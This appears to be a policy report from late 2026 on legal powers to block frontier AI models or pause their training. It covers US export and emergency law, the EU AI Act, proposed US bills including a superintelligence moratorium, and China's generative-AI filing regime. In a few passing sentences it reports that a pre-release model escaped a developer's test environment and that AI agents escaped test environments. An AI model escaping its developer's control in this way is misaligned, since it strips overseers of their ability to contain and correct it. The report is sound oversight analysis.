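Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a much gentler policy. He had scrapped an earlier draft in May, and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that it would have required 90 days of testing before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, makes the review voluntary and shortens it:

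1. The government tests a model's hacking abilities with a classified set of benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

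The public may wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually follows the partner stage, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The review also would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, and "development" includes training. But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore require an export licence without breaching the president's order. A developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c) in any case, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

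The action against Anthropic made the voluntary review look less voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls the voluntariness of the review "the real question facing industry". A legal briefing, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice. That seems right for any developer planning a major release, but it is much less clear what Kessler could threaten if a company kept a new model for its own use.

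The government can delay a model's full public launch by asking, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the models to the government in advance, and on 26 June it released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He was negotiating under pressure, because Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks.

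The delay did not stop OpenAI from running its new models in-house. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, relies even more on cooperation. The Associated Press reported that Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force and gives officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing anything. An auditor might eventually help to verify a pause, if the government had ordered one and told the auditor what to look for.

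### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

Lawyers have looked for a firmer basis than export law, and one candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from supplying certain cloud services to Russia, which is a closer precedent for restricting access to AI than anything in the export regulations.

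The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless considers this statute an even weaker basis for the Fable order. Congress barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argues that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials. An existing emergency order on communications technology was designed for risky imports, whereas Anthropic was serving customers abroad. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The statute fits a domestic training run even less well, because an American company using its own staff and chips may not be dealing with any foreigner.

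The Defense Production Act covers purely domestic business. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. This is probably the closest a president has come to regulating frontier training directly, but developers did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

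Presidents mostly use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce more, or to put the government's orders first, but it also gives them broader powers to allocate scarce materials and facilities. A president might try to use these powers to move chips from a frontier training run to military work, which would interrupt the run. But if the real purpose were to stop the company from building a more capable model, a judge might reject the defence need as a pretext.

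A halt under any of these statutes would also have to satisfy *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. Whether to halt frontier training would almost certainly be such a question, and none of these laws mentions a halt. The government might have a better chance with a short, specific order against one dangerous model, especially if it could show a judge evidence of a threat to national security.

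The free-speech objection is harder to assess. The exception for informational materials and a similar one for published software in the export regulations both reflect First Amendment values. A ban on access stops people from receiving a model's answers, which resembles a restriction on information. A ban on training is further from speech, because the computation does not itself communicate anything. The government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous industrial process, while the company would reply, as Brookings suggested, that it has a right to use machines to learn from lawful data. The government's argument looks stronger for a rule that limits computation regardless of the data's content than for one that bars models from learning particular subjects.

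### Why the June order did not stop training

In June 2026 the executive suspended worldwide access to two finished Anthropic models for 18 days and delayed the public launch of another company's models. Nothing so far shows that it can stop a domestic training run. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released its models, and his order did not require the company to delete them or stop work on a successor. Anthropic trained its new safety filter during the suspension.

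The order came closest to affecting development through its effect on staff. A control on a model's weights would bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from working with them. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and in the long run would make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent. If BIS applied such a control to unfinished models, projects that relied on foreign researchers would slow. But the remaining staff could carry on, so the delay would depend on how many of a company's staff were barred and have little to do with how dangerous its model was.

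A long suspension could also deprive a developer of the revenue that pays for its next training run. Eighteen days was too short to test this, and a company with enough cash could use the time to train on the chips no longer serving customers. Export law gives officials more control when a developer needs hardware from another country, but very little when an American company trains a model at home with American staff and shares it with no one.

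## Laws that let, or would let, governments block models or pause training

Lutnick used export law against Anthropic in June because no American statute deals with withdrawing an AI model. Since August 2026, a European Union law has let officials demand that a developer take a model off the European market, although they cannot stop the developer from training it. Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed American laws that would go further, including one that would halt frontier training altogether.

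### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including every frontier model sold in Europe. Developers have had duties under it since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026. The Commission's main powers to investigate, block and fine are in Articles 92, 93 and 101.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when its developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law. The office can also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to public safety, health, rights or society that could spread widely from one of the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission can hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

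Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk in the EU. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", even though these are the harshest steps. In practice the Commission would almost certainly want an evaluation first, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can instead make the offer binding and close the case.

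A developer that ignores such a demand, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Act sets no time limit on a withdrawal.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. It has had the power to do so for only a few months, and a developer would have good reason to settle before a formal demand.

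These powers do not cover training. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and its introductory notes also exempt most use that is purely internal. After withdrawing a model from the EU market, a developer could keep training in California and selling the model everywhere else. Losing European customers would hurt the company, but would not necessarily delay its next model.

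### Proposals in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill would set up a programme of standardised and classified tests at the Department of Energy, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The text on Congress.wiki would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced system without complying with the programme, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. To comply, the developer would have to cooperate and hand over information, but the model would not have to pass the tests.

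Four later proposals would let somebody say no:

| | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's five principles | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Release or use of frontier models | Development, release and internal use of models above 10^26 operations | Training, internal use and release of advanced models | Training, modification and new releases above 10^25 operations (House version), plus all superintelligence |
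| **Who decides** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary | Regulators | Congress, by passing the act, and later a new department |
| **On what finding** | An imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | A present or impending risk of similar harm | A failed safety test or threshold | None about any particular model |
| **For how long** | No limit reported | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research, otherwise until the model meets the standard | Until the department is staffed and has issued rules; permanently for superintelligence |
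| **Penalty** | None reported | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison | None reported | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" |

### Anthropic's draft bill

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted to lawmakers in October 2026. The Commerce Department would keep a register of independent evaluators, who would assess the labs. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

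No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Under this draft, Lutnick could not have taken Fable 5 offline with a letter. He would have had to persuade a judge that more than 50 people might soon die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage might exceed $1 billion. His known evidence was a few software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an attack, which would probably not have been enough.

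Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the June order, and a judge is some protection against political favouritism. But the high standard would also protect a developer that had tested its model badly, as long as nobody could show that a disaster was close. The standard would be very hard to meet for a model that was dangerous mainly because it helped build a much more capable successor, since the harm might be several models away.

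According to Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, objected that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it would let the company race towards recursive self-improvement without constraint. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and consistent with the company's published framework. Bullock overstates his case slightly, because the draft would at least have brought in outside evaluators. But he is right that it would take more power from the rest of the government than it would give to Commerce.

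### The FRONTIER Act

Anthropic's draft closely resembles H.R. 9925, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July with four colleagues, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Both use the same figures for deaths and damage. The main difference is that H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary act without first going to court.

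Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. This goes further than the EU's power, because it could stop a company from training a model that it had no plans to sell. The process has several stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate.
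2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The department must show the developer its evidence and prove that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the current facts.

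The first provisional and final orders could therefore stop a training run for up to 135 days. Renewals are unlimited, so a halt could last for years if the secretary kept finding the same danger. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that person's agreement.

A developer would know much more about such an order than Anthropic knew in June. Each order must describe what makes the model dangerous and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Congress must receive a copy within three days, and the secretary must publish final orders with sensitive details removed. A developer that applies to have an order lifted must get an answer within 14 days.

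Courts have a smaller initial role than in Anthropic's draft. Until a final order was issued, a developer could go to court only on constitutional grounds, so it might lose 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. A judge could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Letting the government act quickly, before that review, seems reasonable if the danger really is imminent, but an official who wanted to punish a company could do a lot of damage in 45 days.

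#### How much training the bill could stop

The finding would be hard to make because "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do this by helping somebody build a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of conduct the definition covers, but the secretary would still have to show that it indicated an impending risk of harm on that scale.

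An order has to name a developer and a model. It also covers later versions of that model and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, new models trained substantially on its outputs. A company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the suspended model or distilling it into a smaller one. But stopping every frontier developer would take a separate finding against each, so a secretary who thought the race itself was the danger could not stop them all with a general order.

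It is also unclear whether the secretary could stop a new model's first training run early. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that an unfinished run below that figure had not yet produced one. In response, the government could cite the bill's definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has only begun such training. If Congress wants a power to stop training, it should settle this in the bill's text.

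The compute threshold may cause more trouble over time, because the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better training methods made a lower threshold necessary, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

A company that violated an order could owe $10 million for each day of each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost $3.65 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of a trillion-dollar company's value. A developer that expected to win the AI race might pay that, but it would find it harder to ignore a court injunction or the prospect of prison terms of up to 10 years for executives who wilfully violated the order.

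The government would depend heavily on private auditors to find the danger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to their unredacted records at any time. This duty would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would have to report serious incidents but would not need a permanent auditor.

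#### The powers the president would lose

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer try to stop a training run for that reason under the Defense Production Act or another emergency law. The bill would replace several uncertain powers with a clear but narrow one.

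This restriction applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Lutnick justified the June order partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models, and a future secretary might argue that an export order on that ground was still lawful. Anthropic's draft, as The News International describes it, would have closed this gap by barring other officials from suspending a model at all.

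### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more than his company had in its October draft. He had already argued for binding rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners, which the US aviation regulator can ground if they fail safety standards. He wanted compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also thought that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than an aeroplane, and that stricter measures might then be necessary.

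His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moves some way towards those stricter measures. Amodei calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" and sets out five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, as Common Dreams summarises the proposal.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if they found it unsafe.
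3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require companies to admit the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, with regulators able to extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).
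5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes this as a block on development once a model passes certain thresholds.

The fifth principle could come close to a moratorium. If a threshold required developers to monitor a model's reasoning reliably and none of them could, they would all have to stop advancing their models until somebody solved the problem. A threshold that required only tests every leading developer already ran would change very little. A bill based on the outline would have to specify the thresholds and who could change them.

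Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi replied that the essay does not explain how the company would notice it was wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. It is a good question, because their joining would remove only the worry about authoritarian states, and Amodei's other two reasons would still count against a pause.

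#### Too slow, too fast, or insincere

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thought the proposed waiting periods were too short. He told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Under any approval regime, how much a wait of that length would slow development depends on how companies use the time.

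Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so a regulator would approve models it did not understand and companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. This objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which requires the secretary to identify a danger before acting. It is weaker against Amodei's fourth principle, because the wait would apply even to a new frontier model that had passed its tests.

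thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but expects companies to write them in whatever way satisfies the law. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and keeps its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. His complaint is a practical one: unless an auditor can reject a report and something happens as a result, a company can learn to produce acceptable paperwork.

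Others doubt that Anthropic will lobby for its chief executive's plan. Amodei promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicted that the company would keep opposing strong bills. To test this, he proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. Both sides can cite Anthropic's recent conduct. It had postponed training its next model, but it had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports.

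### A moratorium written into law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would require every developer of a covered system to stop when the pause began, including one whose model had passed every test. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer may continue until an official finds that its model is dangerous.

This makes it a true moratorium, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft create powers to block individual models. Congress itself would order the halt, so no secretary or judge would need to be persuaded first. The halt would cover a whole class of systems and last until conditions were met. Covering the whole class also avoids Westover and Sheffield's objection, at least during the pause, because nobody would have to tell dangerous models from safe ones.

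Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. According to The Standard, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had established the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and the ban on superintelligence would stay in place.

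The penalties are the toughest of any proposal here. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

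The conditions for ending the pause are less carefully designed than the penalties. The bill sets no fixed end date for the pause, and officials could argue for a long time about when a department was fully staffed. A president who disliked regulation could end the pause by appointing friendly officials who quickly issued weak rules, but leaving the department empty would prolong it. A president who wanted a permanent halt could therefore never finish hiring. The pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years while officials worked on a review framework, and they did not have to build a new department first.

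#### The argument between brakes and pacing

Sanders thinks Amodei's approach is too weak. According to Orlando Advocate, he compared the AI race to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver had to "hit the brakes", not just slow down a little. Casar answered Amodei's November essay by writing that blog posts were nice but laws were better. He had complained in an earlier release from Sanders's office that the technology was "less regulated than the average food truck".

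Sanders's image leaves out what Amodei expects to happen while the car slows down. If the extra months let researchers find and fix dangerous behaviour, slowing down may be enough. If they make little progress, it only postpones the accident. Nobody can say how long the safety problems will take to solve, so there is a strong case for a halt that lasts until they are solved rather than until a set date. Sanders's bill does not quite provide this either, because its pause would end once a department has written rules, which could happen before the problems are solved.

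Some people who build frontier models agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, backed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These endorsements show real alarm inside the labs, but not how many others there would accept the pause.

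Opponents warn that slowing AI development in the United States would weaken American competitiveness. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but American companies would have to stop whether or not anyone else had agreed. thezvi thinks the United States has a large enough lead, and enough ways to slow China, that this worry is weaker than Amodei suggests. His argument is more convincing for a pause of several months than for one that lasts until the federal government has set up a department.

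Sanders had tried a less direct method in March, with a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards against the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate (2026)). The bill would limit how fast computing capacity could grow, but it would not stop a developer from training a frontier model in an existing data centre.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals has become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September. Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill also went to committees. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

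They will do so in a more favourable Congress, because Democrats won the midterm elections and take control in January. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the House ban, wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". A Democratic majority can give these bills hearings and votes that Republican leaders might have refused.

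A moratorium would be hard to pass into law. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, and his June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its voluntary review scheme. He can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore need many Republican votes, and it had little chance of even a majority in the old Congress.

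Narrower bills already have some Republican support. In September, a bipartisan group of 10 House members asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills after AI agents escaped from test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune, who was majority leader when they wrote it, will lose that position when Democrats take over the Senate, but his support could still bring in the Republican votes a bill would need. It is not yet clear whether their draft would let anyone stop a training run.

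#### The fight over state laws

The dispute most likely to hold up a compromise is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a 10-year ban on state AI regulation through a clause in Trump's tax bill. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed it, and Amodei called it "too blunt", as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

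The FRONTIER Act would override much less state law. It would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Its sponsors are targeting laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

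But the definition's section on audits includes any requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" training a model, if it relates to catastrophic risk. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, therefore could not set up its own approval regime for dangerous training runs. A state law that banned such runs, without any audit or approval, might survive, though a developer would certainly challenge it. The bill would create a federal power to stop individual models but take away one of the few other ways to stop training.

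Anthropic's October draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. thezvi agreed with him on both points. If Anthropic lobbies for Amodei's November position, it will have to oppose a clause much like the one it promoted in October.

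Preemption has drawn Republican objections too. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter" when lawmakers were discussing an earlier bipartisan draft. A bill that overrides state laws could lose votes in both parties, while one that leaves them alone gives companies less reason to support it. The most likely law while Trump is president is one that lets the government stop a particular model in an emergency and overrides a limited set of state rules. A moratorium like the one Sanders wants would probably need a different president, or an incident bad enough to change many Republicans' minds.

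## Approval before release, and what China's review of generative AI shows

The American laws most likely to pass would let a developer continue until an official found something dangerous, but China has required many public AI services to get clearance before release since August 2023. Its regulator has cleared more than 1,200, and Chinese companies have kept releasing larger models since then. How much an approval rule slows development depends mostly on what a developer may do while waiting for approval.

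### What a waiting period costs

Suppose a developer takes 180 days to get from one generation of models to the next, or about two generations a year. If it must wait 60 days before it can begin the following generation, the cycle grows to 240 days and the developer manages about 1.5 generations a year. With a 90-day wait, the cycle takes 270 days and the yearly figure falls to 1.35. If the cycle normally takes c days and the wait lasts w days, the share of generations lost is

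w / (c + w)

This gives a loss of 25 per cent for the 60-day wait and 33 per cent for the 90-day wait, the two ends of the range that Amodei suggested. The loss depends heavily on how fast the developer was moving before:

| Normal cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

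A fixed wait therefore holds developers back more as AI speeds up research. Even if a developer could build a new model instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year. This makes a waiting period a sensible way to slow recursive self-improvement, because it restricts very fast developers while barely affecting slow ones.

The formula assumes that all work on the next generation stops during the wait, which is too pessimistic. Under Amodei's proposal, researchers could still use the previous model. If that let them work at two-thirds of their usual speed, they would do 60 days' work in a 90-day wait and fall only 30 days behind. The loss would then be 14 per cent instead of 33.

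A 90-day wait before public release delays customers' access to each model, but the next training run begins on schedule, so the developer still produces two generations a year. The voluntary American review delays customers in this way.

If the authority approves nothing because it has too few staff or no workable test, it stops the whole industry when the law requires written approval before anyone may proceed. If applications instead succeed automatically once a deadline passes, the authority can cause only a limited delay.

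### Which services China reviews

Seven central government departments, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator if they offer services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This roughly means services that could influence what many people think or help them organise.

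This is formally a filing duty, but it works much like a licence because companies must complete the filing before they launch and the regulator can refuse to list a service.

The exemption that matters most for a moratorium is in Article 2 of the Measures, which excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very large model, and let its researchers use it to build a better one, without any review under these rules.

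The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) advises foreign companies that a tool used only by their own employees generally falls outside the Measures, although privacy and data laws still apply. Services for business customers are harder to classify because the Measures do not define "the public". Some lawyers would exempt a closed system for a few named clients, while others would apply the Measures to a standard product that any business can buy.

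After a launch, officials can make a provider explain its training data and algorithms. They can order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum corporate fine to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed*. A large developer could easily afford that, so suspension is probably the bigger threat.

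### What the tests look for

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, describes the assessment in detail. It has applied since 1 November 2025. A provider needs three banks of questions, and its assessors draw samples from each:

| Type of question | Minimum in bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
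|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for 31 kinds of unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, among other subjects. The 90 per cent test applies to the model's output before any separate filter removes or changes it. Providers must update all three banks at least monthly.

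Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, extremism and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not mention designing biological weapons, hacking, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The pass mark is also too lenient for frontier risks. A model can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable when the unsafe answers are insults, but a single good set of instructions for making a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. An authority that wanted to control these risks could copy China's procedure but would need different tests.

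The standard imposes some duties on training. A developer must sample each source of data before collecting it, and leave the source out if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Later, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent of those items must be acceptable. The developer must also look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave. These rules affect what a model learns but do not limit how capable it may become.

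After an important update, the company repeats the safety assessment itself, which is a weak check on products that change every few weeks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### From a local office to the national list

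The review goes through these steps:

1. The company assesses its service against the standard, or has an outside body do it.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city, which carries out the first review.
3. The local office sends the application to the CAC, which decides whether to add the service to the national list.
4. The CAC publishes the new entries, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

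A company that builds an application on somebody else's approved model can register with the local office instead of making a separate national filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing had cut its average filing time from four months to two by giving applicants individual guidance. By then, companies in the city had completed 216 filings. If a laboratory had to stop all research during a four-month review, its six-month development cycle would take ten months, and it would produce 40 per cent fewer generations of models over the same period. Chinese laboratories can keep working during the review, so it need not reduce the number they produce.

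The national list has grown quickly. The figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The totals for the end of 2024 and April 2026 are calculated from the additions these sources report.

| End of | Services on the national list | Applications registered locally |
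|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color warns that these figures don't count models or companies. The figures also leave out applicants who failed or gave up, so they can't show how strict the regulator is.

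In 2026 the government extended the system to new products. On 15 July the CAC approved AI services that run on smartphones for the first time, clearing seven, including services from Apple, Samsung and Huawei (Caixin, *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence*, 2026). Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect the same day. Their published draft would have required a new security assessment after a major technical change or when a service reached a million registered users (Picozza, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, 2026). Any approval regime could usefully review products again as they grow, because a fault that is harmless in a small service can do a lot of damage in a large one.

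Many companies have ignored the rules. In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses that included launching models without the required filing. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The count covers several kinds of violation, so we can't tell from it how many products had skipped the review. Huawei had meanwhile added a check of AI filings to its app store, which gives the regulator some help because Huawei already controls access to customers there.

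### Whether review has slowed Chinese AI

Apple is the clearest case of a delay. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024), a senior CAC official told the Financial Times in 2024 that foreign companies would face a "difficult and long process" unless they used approved Chinese models. Apple's AI features then stayed out of China for nearly two years, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.

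Apple accidentally launched its Apple Intelligence features in China in March 2026 and quickly withdrew them. In The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, a Shanghai lawyer said Apple still risked a penalty. One feature relied on a Google service that China blocks.

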